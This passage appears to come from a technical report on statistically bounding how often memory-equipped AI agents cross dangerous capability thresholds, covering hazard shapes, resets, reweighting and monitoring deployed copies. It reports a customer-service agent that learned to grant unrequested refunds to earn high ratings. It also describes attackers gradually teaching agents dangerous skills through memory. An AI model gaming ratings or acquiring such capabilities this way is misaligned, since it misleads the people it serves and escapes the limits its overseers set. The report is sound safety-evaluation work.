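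| Task length, in half-lives | Success, constant hazard | Success, Weibull shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Between 0.5 and 2 half-lives, the two curves differ by at most about 7 percentage points. But at 10 half-lives, one success rate is more than 30 times the other.

These analyses model failure at a task, so their estimated shapes don't carry over to crossings. They measure time as human working time within one task, whereas a crossing study counts tasks over months of use. Their data points for long tasks also come from different tasks than those for short ones, rather than from following the same attempts for longer. The 0.7 in the first table is therefore only an illustration, and to claim the 22% bound, an analyst would need separate evidence that the hazard of crossing falls.

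### A sudden change at round 60

Some studies have followed agents for long enough to show how memory changes them, though none measured a dangerous capability. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that saved its past actions and customers' ratings of them. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test queries and recorded how often it responded unsafely, for example by offering a refund nobody had asked for.

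The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. An evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have seen five steady checkpoints and no warning of the change.

This is one scenario with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and it measures the rate of unsafe behaviour. Each checkpoint has ten queries, so one query can move the rate by 10 percentage points. The result shows that a steady record can end abruptly, but one jump can't show whether the hazard was rising, constant or falling. If every round had the same 1% chance of producing a misleading reward, a typical record would also stay flat and then jump, and 63% of agents would have jumped by round 100.

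Shao and colleagues contrast this with models that retrain themselves on their own data, whose safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. But they plotted those results as smoothed curves, and smoothing can make a sudden drop look gradual.

### Gains that keep growing

If an agent's skill builds up over many tasks, the hazard can stay near zero throughout a short test and rise later. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern for ordinary tasks. Its memory system scores each finished task and uses the score to decide which notes to keep, merge or discard. The paper compares this system with others on streams of tasks, without clearing the memory within a stream, and gives the average success rate up to each of five points. The systems performed similarly at first, and the gaps between them grew later. By the end of 684 web tasks, Qwen-3.5-Plus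 had solved 58.4% with MemGuard and 44.2% without any memory.

In a longer experiment, Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, on 2,294 real software repairs in chronological order. They split the repairs into five successive windows of about 459 each.

| Window | MemGuard's lead within the window, in points | MemGuard's lead since the start, in points |
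|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.04 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 5.88 | 2.96 |

A 300-task test would have ended inside the first window, where there was no difference. The last column also shows why cumulative averages are a poor guide to present capability. MemGuard's lead at the end of the stream was twice its average lead, because the average still included the early repairs.

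The long experiment didn't include an agent without memory, so the growing lead could mean that MemGuard kept improving or that ReasoningBank got worse. The researchers ran each system only twice, with the repairs in the same order. But the shorter streams suggest that notes can keep helping for hundreds of tasks. If a dangerous skill grew the same way, the 39% bound would be too low.

### Gains that reverse

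Memory can also make an agent worse. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. In the result that Ding and colleagues call the starkest of its kind, memory that a model repeatedly rewrites helps the agent at first, then makes it worse than it would be with no memory. They attribute the harm to how much the agent has written.

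In the experiments behind this claim, however, the method of updating memory seems to matter more than the amount written. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied consolidation, in which a model condenses its records of past tasks into general lessons. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then received the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 10 of the 19. When it instead consolidated all the same solutions in a single update, it still solved all 19.

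The researchers chose the puzzles because the model could already solve them, so some decline was likely by chance. They therefore repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Average success was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles this way can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model was using its memory both times.

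Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memories over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

They say every model ended at or below its no-memory score, but in their own figures Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above that score. Part of each model's decline from its peak is probably due to chance, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores.

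Claude Sonnet 5 finished this test at 48%, but it would have crossed a 50% threshold earlier in the run, and even a brief crossing counts. This pattern suggests a hazard that rises early and then falls. Once a run has passed its peak without crossing, it is less likely to cross later.

A developer shouldn't count on that decline, because it comes from a fault that developers want to fix. In a related experiment, agents that could choose how to handle their records mostly kept them in full, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate them. An update to the memory program could therefore remove the decline during a deployment.

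The loss of recall that Zhu and colleagues found also depended on the design of the memory. One simple system searched its full history and retrieved a fixed number of passages, and its accuracy dropped once a fact had more versions than the search could return. Accuracy held up when the model edited its own memory. A test that ended before any fact had that many versions would have missed the drop.

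In their model swaps, the loss of stored facts was 21 percentage points smaller than without a swap when GPT-6 Luna took over a self-edited memory from GPT-4o mini, and 18 points larger when the swap was reversed. A year-long deployment may well include a model upgrade, and the hazard could change abruptly at that point even if it had been constant before.

### Which shapes remain possible

The 60 clean runs exclude only shapes under which more than 4.9% of agents would cross within the first 300 tasks. The published studies measure other things, so they don't narrow the choice much further, though they make some assumptions easier to defend than others.

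The assumption that the hazard never rises is hard to defend for an agent that starts with an empty memory and needs many notes to become dangerous. Its notes can't take it across the threshold until it has written them, so its hazard must start near zero and rise at some point. The assumption is more plausible if a single note is enough, as with the refund in the customer-service experiment, and the chance of writing such a note doesn't grow.

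The hazard could plausibly fall late in the deployment if the agent's memory deteriorates, but the evaluator would have to show that deterioration in the product under test and rule out updates that repair it. The hazard could also rise for thousands of tasks. If the evaluator can't justify a limit on that rise, the bound for an uninterrupted deployment of 3,000 tasks remains 100%.

### Clearing the memory

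The developer can avoid the question by making sure that no copy ever works for longer than the test runs did. Suppose the developer restores the tested starting state every 300 tasks. A deployment of 3,000 tasks is then ten separate stretches, and each begins exactly as a test run began. If each stretch has a crossing probability of at most *p*, the probability of at least one crossing in ten independent stretches is at most

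1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

With *p* at 4.9%, this is 39%. That matches the bound for a hazard that never rises, but here the hazard can have any shape within the 300 tasks, and its shape after that doesn't matter.

The ten stretches may not be independent, because they all serve the same customer. If some customers' work is riskier in every stretch, crossings concentrate among those customers' copies, and the probability that a randomly chosen copy crosses is below 39%. For other kinds of dependence, the probability is at most 10 × 4.9%, or 49%, by the union bound.

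The 4.9% applies to a stretch only if that stretch still resembles the test runs. Later stretches may not, because a customer's requests may become harder over the year or include work that wasn't in the test streams. The tasks may also come in a different order, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that order affects what an agent learns.

Most importantly, the reset must remove everything the agent has learned. Deleting its notes may not be enough, because the coding agent could have saved a useful script in the firm's code or written a long comment explaining how to find a certain kind of flaw. After the reset, it would read them as part of its next task. The customer might also keep a copy of the old notes and paste them back in.

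Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem inside memory systems. Deleting an entry typically removes it from the main store, but summaries based on it and the numerical index used for searching can remain, and the agent may still retrieve them. A reliable reset therefore replaces the whole state with a saved copy. An accidental rollback like the one Lovelace and colleagues recorded may restore only part of the state, so it doesn't count as a reliable reset.

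The evaluator can check for leaks by running some tests through several resets, with the same customer files throughout. Tests immediately after each reset should give the same results as the test at time zero, apart from chance variation. If scores rise from one stretch to the next, something is carrying over across the resets.

At each reset, the developer could restore a fixed library of useful notes instead of an empty memory, as long as all the test runs started with that library. This would keep some of the benefit of experience, though each customer would still lose whatever the agent had learned about their work since the last reset. Resets also limit how long a crossing lasts. If a copy crosses the threshold at task 200, it loses the capability when it is reset at task 300, unless someone has already copied its memory.

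If the hazard falls over time, however, resets can increase the risk, because they keep returning the agent to its most dangerous period. With a Weibull shape of 0.7, the bound for 3,000 tasks is 22% without resets and 39% with them.

Resetting more often doesn't necessarily lower the bound either. If the developer resets every 150 tasks and the evaluator knows only that 60 runs stayed clean, each of the 20 stretches has a bound of 4.9%, and the bound for all 20 together rises to 63%. With the same number of test tasks, the evaluator could instead do 120 runs of 150 tasks each. If all of them stay clean, the bound is again 39%.

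### Running longer tests

The evaluator can also test for the full length of the deployment. Sixty runs of 300 tasks use 18,000 tasks, enough for six runs of 3,000. Six clean runs give a bound of 39% without resets or any assumption about the shape of the hazard. For a year-long deployment, the six long runs are better evidence than the 60 short ones, although they provide less evidence about the first 300 tasks.

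A bound of 39% is too weak for most purposes. To bring the bound for 3,000 tasks down to 1%, the evaluator needs far more clean runs:

| Design | Clean runs needed | Total tasks | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-task runs, no resets | 2,981 | 894,300 | The hazard never rises |
| 300-task runs, resets every 300 tasks in deployment | 2,981 | 894,300 | Nothing survives a reset |
| 3,000-task runs, no resets | 299 | 897,000 | The test covers the whole deployment |

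The first two figures come from requiring each 300-task stretch to have a crossing probability of at most about 0.1%, since the probabilities for ten such stretches add up to about 1%. All three designs use nearly the same total number of tasks, so relying on a constant hazard saves almost no computation compared with full-length tests. It mainly saves time, because each run finishes sooner.

That saving may be smaller than it looks, because tests can run much faster than deployments. At ten minutes a task, an evaluator can run 3,000 tasks in about three weeks, and can carry out many such runs at once. A customer who sets ten tasks a day needs 300 days to reach 3,000. Full-length testing is therefore feasible before release, provided the simulated year includes the model upgrades and workload changes that the developer expects in the real one.

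## Using the estimate in a safety case and judging whether it holds

A bound is useful in a safety case only if readers can tell which agents it covers. A complete claim for the coding agent might read:

> Each copy of Coding Agent 4.2 has at most a 5.1% probability of reaching a true success rate of 80% on Cyber Test C, version 2, within its first 300 tasks (95% confidence). The claim covers up to 100 copies. They use the model weights of 3 August 2026, and their only tools are an editor, a terminal and a package search. Each copy starts with an empty memory that no other copy can read. Memory program 1.7 adds at most three notes per task. The customers are firms with fewer than 50 staff, and they use the agent for software maintenance. The developer shuts each copy down after 300 tasks.

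The claim is based on the constructed study in which 60 separate runs finished 300 tasks and none passed. The 5.1% is corrected for crossings that a test with a pass mark of 28 out of 40 would miss.

| Item left out | What the developer could then do under the same claim |
|---|---|
| System version | Put a stronger model behind the same product name |
| Memory design | Let all copies share one store, with notes from 30,000 tasks |
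| Starting state | Load 2,000 notes from a customer's old agent on the first day |
| Task population | Sell the agent to a firm that breaks into networks for a living |
| Threshold test | Switch to a harder test after a copy scores 30 out of 40 |
| Horizon | Run each copy for 3,000 tasks, where the bound may be 100% |
| Number of copies | Deploy 10,000, of which about 500 could cross |
| Bound | Call a crossing "unlikely", which could mean 1% or 30% |
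| Confidence | Report "at most 1.2%", which the same runs support with 50% confidence |

Even if the full claim holds, an average of up to five in 100 copies could cross the threshold. Developers who rely on the claim for an inability argument have to explain why five such agents would be tolerable, or include safeguards in the safety case as well.

### When real customers differ from the test streams

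The mix of customers is the easiest difference to correct for. In a hypothetical study of 100 runs, 80 simulate customers who ask only for routine maintenance and 20 simulate customers who also ask for security reviews. In the deployment, each type of customer has half of the copies.

| Customer type | Test runs | Crossings | Estimated crossing probability | Share of deployed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
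| Routine maintenance | 80 | 1 | 1.25% | 50% |
| Security reviews | 20 | 4 | 20% | 50% |

The study as a whole gives 5 crossings in 100 runs, or 5%. To reweight it, the analyst multiplies each type's crossing probability by its share of the deployment and adds the results:

0.5 × 1.25% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.6%

Reweighting also changes a bound calculated from clean runs. Suppose 48 of the 60 clean runs simulated routine customers and 12 simulated security customers, but the deployment is split equally between the two. The worst case is that only the security customers' agents ever cross. Twelve clean runs can't rule out a 22% crossing probability for those agents, so the bound for all copies is half of that, 11%, which rises to about 11.5% after allowing for missed crossings. The original 5.1% bound applies only if the deployment has the same mix of customers as the test.

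The method fails for a type that no run simulated, because there is no result to multiply. If 5% of the copies go to firms that write security software, and none of the test streams resembled their work, the analyst has to allow for all of those copies crossing. The bound becomes 0.95 × 5.1% + 5%, or 9.8%.

Each type also has to describe a customer's whole mix of tasks rather than a single task. An agent that does half routine work and half security reviews may not carry a risk halfway between those of agents that do only one. It may combine a debugging method from one kind of task with knowledge of common flaws from the other, so the evaluator needs to test agents on that mix.

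### New tools and new models

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its affordances, such as the tools and permissions that let it act. A note on how to narrow down the cause of a crash may be harmless while the agent has only an editor, but much more useful for finding security flaws once the agent can automatically generate thousands of test inputs. Some thresholds explicitly include tools. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines one way to reach its Critical cybersecurity level by what a "tool-augmented model" can do.

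The agent may add the tool itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, studied agents that expand their own memories and toolsets. They found that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection against the resulting changes in behaviour. They measured unsafe behaviour, such as reusing unsafe tools, rather than dangerous capability, but a claim that assumes a fixed list of tools still needs stronger enforcement than an instruction.

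The sample claim no longer applies once the agent gets a new tool or model. But if the final snapshots of all 60 runs are still available, the evaluator can connect each one to the new model and repeat the threshold test. If none passes, at most 5.1% of such memories put the new system above the threshold immediately. This takes 2,400 test attempts and no ordinary tasks. The repeated test doesn't measure what the new model will learn next, so some runs must also continue from the snapshots. Because a customer might upgrade at any point, the evaluator should also include snapshots taken after 50 or 150 tasks.

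### Users who teach the agent

A customer who deliberately trains the agent to cross the threshold is not a random draw from ordinary customers, and reweighting cannot correct for that. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose seemingly harmless requests for chemistry tutoring gradually change which requests the agent refuses or what it specialises in. Attackers, they note, can search for input sequences that ordinary test runs never reach. One such customer among 100 is enough to produce a crossing, even if the probability under ordinary use is close to zero.

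Evaluators can address this by imitating the attacker. They build the strongest memory or skill library they can, give it to the agent and run the threshold test. If the agent still falls well short of the threshold, it matters much less when ordinary notes would take it across.

No published test of exactly this kind appears to exist, but *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows how far an attacker can improve an agent on a small budget. The attacker had eight hours of computing on an H100, a processor used for AI, costing less than $36. The attacker could use only the agent itself, which ran on the openly available model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and feedback on whether an attempt had worked, with no help from experts or stronger models.

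The main test consisted of 36 practice problems from a security competition for high school students. The researchers tried five kinds of improvement:

- making repeated attempts;
- allowing more steps per attempt;
- having the model revise its instructions after a failure;
- training the model on its own successful solutions;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

With the best of these, success rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline of 0.58, to at least 0.81.

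Part of the improvement comes from retrying, because the baseline allowed one attempt per problem and the methods with the largest gains allowed several. But revising the instructions did better than plain repetition. The revisions are the closest thing in the study to saved notes, because the model based each one on its last failure and its earlier revisions. The agent's memory was otherwise cleared before every attempt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a store of notes.

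Five passes of training on 33 successful solutions, collected from a separate set of 54 practice problems, also improved the model's results on the 36 test problems. After ten passes, its solutions had become less varied, and it gained less from repeated attempts. This 2025 study tested a small model from 2024 on easy problems, so its results don't measure how capable current agents are. But it shows that testing an agent as released can understate what a determined user will get from it.

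Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until performance stops improving, and reporting evidence that it has stopped. The same rule would work for a memory test. Evaluators could collect the most useful notes from all their runs, let the agent practise on related tasks with correct feedback, and ask security experts to add advice. They should try several versions of the memory, because extra notes can lower an agent's score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they haven't found the strongest memory.

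They also need a rule about what the memory may contain. If it includes the answers to the test problems, almost any agent will pass. A reasonable rule allows anything a user could obtain or teach, except the answers.

### Choosing between the two approaches

Testing an agent with the strongest memory evaluators can build avoids many of the difficulties of a survival study. It needs no simulated customers, no limit on the number of tasks and no assumption about how copies depend on one another. But the result depends heavily on the evaluators' skill, and they can't put a 95% confidence level on the claim that nobody could write better notes. If the agent fails with the best memory they could build in three weeks, a user with a year and better ideas might still succeed.

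If the agent passes, however, a developer would learn that a dangerous memory exists, but not whether one copy in ten or one in a million would develop it in ordinary use, while fixing crashes for small firms. The survival estimate provides that proportion and includes harmful combinations of notes that no expert would have thought to write, but it doesn't cover deliberate improvement.

The memory test is usually the better place to start, because it takes weeks, while a survival study requires running tens of thousands of tasks. If the agent stays far below the threshold, and its score stopped rising long before the evaluators stopped trying, a survival study adds little. If the agent crosses the threshold or comes close, the developer needs safeguards against users who would teach it the dangerous capability. A survival study is then worth running if the developer also wants to know how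 often those safeguards will be needed for an agent that became dangerous by accident.

### What the published frameworks require

The current safety policies of two leading developers do not say what should happen when a deployed system becomes more capable through memory.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither condition applies to an old model with a growing store of notes. The regular reports could cover the problem, since they must include evidence about each model's capabilities, but the policy has no provision on memory and doesn't require Anthropic to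 test a model with the memories its customers have built up.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer. It treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. It also commits the company to record why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. A developer could list the items of the sample claim in that record, such as the 300-task limit.

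The framework also explains how OpenAI will meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By its account, OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it need not update a report if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed".

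Adding a memory feature might count as a riskier integration. It is much less clear whether the duty would apply when the feature stays the same but customers' notes accumulate. Because the weights haven't changed, a company could conclude that the model's capabilities haven't either. The framework doesn't mention memory, even in its description of the duty under the code.

OpenAI (2026) published this framework in May and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. This was an inability argument for a whole product line, and it would now need a time limit for agents with memory.

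### Testing deployed copies

After release, evaluators can check the claim against real use by testing snapshots of customers' agents. The sample should be random, because customers who volunteer may use their agents for unusually harmless work.

How much these results add depends on which copies could enter the sample. Suppose evaluators choose 40 copies that have completed 150 tasks, follow them to 300 tasks and find no crossings. If every copy was eligible, including any that had already crossed the threshold, all 40 results count in full and, together with the original 60 runs, lower the bound from 5.1% to 3.1%.

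If the developer has already withdrawn copies that looked dangerous, the 40 copies enter the study late and provide evidence only about tasks 151 to 300. The bound then stays at 5.1%, because all the remaining risk could lie in the first 150 tasks.

Combining the two groups assumes that test runs and deployed copies are equally likely to cross, which is part of what the evaluators want to check. They should therefore analyse the deployed copies separately first. If all 40 copies have full histories and none has crossed, they give a bound of 7.5% on their own. This bound is weaker than the combined one, but it doesn't depend on how well the test runs simulated customers.

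The plan must also state which result will require the developer to withdraw the claim. Waiting until the data are statistically inconsistent with the bound would be a mistake. If the true crossing probability were exactly 5.1%, the chance that five or more of 40 copies cross would be 5.2%. The result would therefore not be surprising at the usual 5% level until six copies had crossed, and the developer would by then have six dangerous agents in use.

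A better rule is to suspend the claim after one confirmed crossing. This will sometimes mean suspending it when the risk is low. If the true probability of crossing is 1% per copy, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 40 copies will cross. For a capability that could cause severe harm, a temporary suspension is usually less harmful than continuing to rely on a claim that may be wrong.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause learning or return the agent to an earlier state when a monitor detects a problem. But passing one more test after the suspicious notes are deleted doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Chen and colleagues found little published evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. Evaluators should therefore let some repaired copies resume learning in a secure environment and test them at later checkpoints before the developer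 reinstates the claim.

### Looking at the data more than once

Repeatedly recalculating the bound as new batches of results arrive weakens its 95% confidence. For example, suppose a developer wants a bound of 5% and starts with 59 runs. If any run crosses the threshold, the developer keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the ordinary 95% bound falls to 5%.

| Runs completed | Most crossings allowed | Chance of having reached a 5% bound by now, if the true probability is 5% |
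|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Any of these rows would be a valid plan if the developer had chosen it in advance, but moving down the table after each disappointing result more than doubles the error rate.

For five planned looks at the data, the simplest fix is to calculate a 99% bound each time. Each bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. However, even a study with no crossings then needs 90 runs.

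A sequential test allows any number of looks. One version, based on methods that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score that starts at 1:

1. After each clean run, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.
2. After each crossing, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
3. If the score ever reaches 20, claim a crossing probability below 5% with 95% confidence.

The 0.05 is the probability that the developer wants to rule out, and the 0.01 is a guess at the true value. If the true probability is 5%, the average multiplier is

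0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

The score starts at 1 and therefore stays at 1 on average. Because it is also always positive, it can reach 20 in at most one study in 20, however often the analyst checks it. If the true probability is above 5%, the score tends to fall. A bad guess in place of 0.01 slows the test but doesn't invalidate it, provided the developer chooses the guess before seeing the results.

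| Crossings so far | Runs needed with one planned look | Runs needed with the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

If no run crosses the threshold, being able to check the results after every run requires 14 extra runs. The developer must count every run in the order it was started and reset the score to 1 whenever the agent changes. Without the reset, the developer could use evidence from a weak model to support a safety claim about a stronger one.

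### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with little time should first check lineages, early stopping and the length of the test. In the 60-run examples, problems with these raised the bound from 4.9% to 39%, 36% and 100% respectively.

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| How many separate lineages did the study include? | Counting 60 branches of six memories as 60 independent runs |
| Why did each unfinished run stop? | Treating runs that staff stopped for alarming scores as ordinary censoring |
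| Did the test runs last as long as the deployment will? | Extending a bound past the last checkpoint without support |
| Which dated model, memory program and tools did the evaluators test? | Using an old result for an upgraded agent |
| What share of truly capable snapshots does the test detect? | Recording a missed crossing as a clean run |
| How many copies will the developer deploy, and do they share memory? | Reading a bound for one copy as a bound for all of them |
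| Which kinds of customer had no test runs? | Reweighting around a group whose risk is unknown |
| How many agent versions did the developer try, and how often did anyone look at the results? | Reporting the luckiest of many bounds as a 95% bound |
| How did the agent score with the strongest memory that evaluators could build? | Ignoring users who deliberately teach the agent |
| Which result will end the claim, and who can suspend the deployment? | Explaining away each crossing after it happens |
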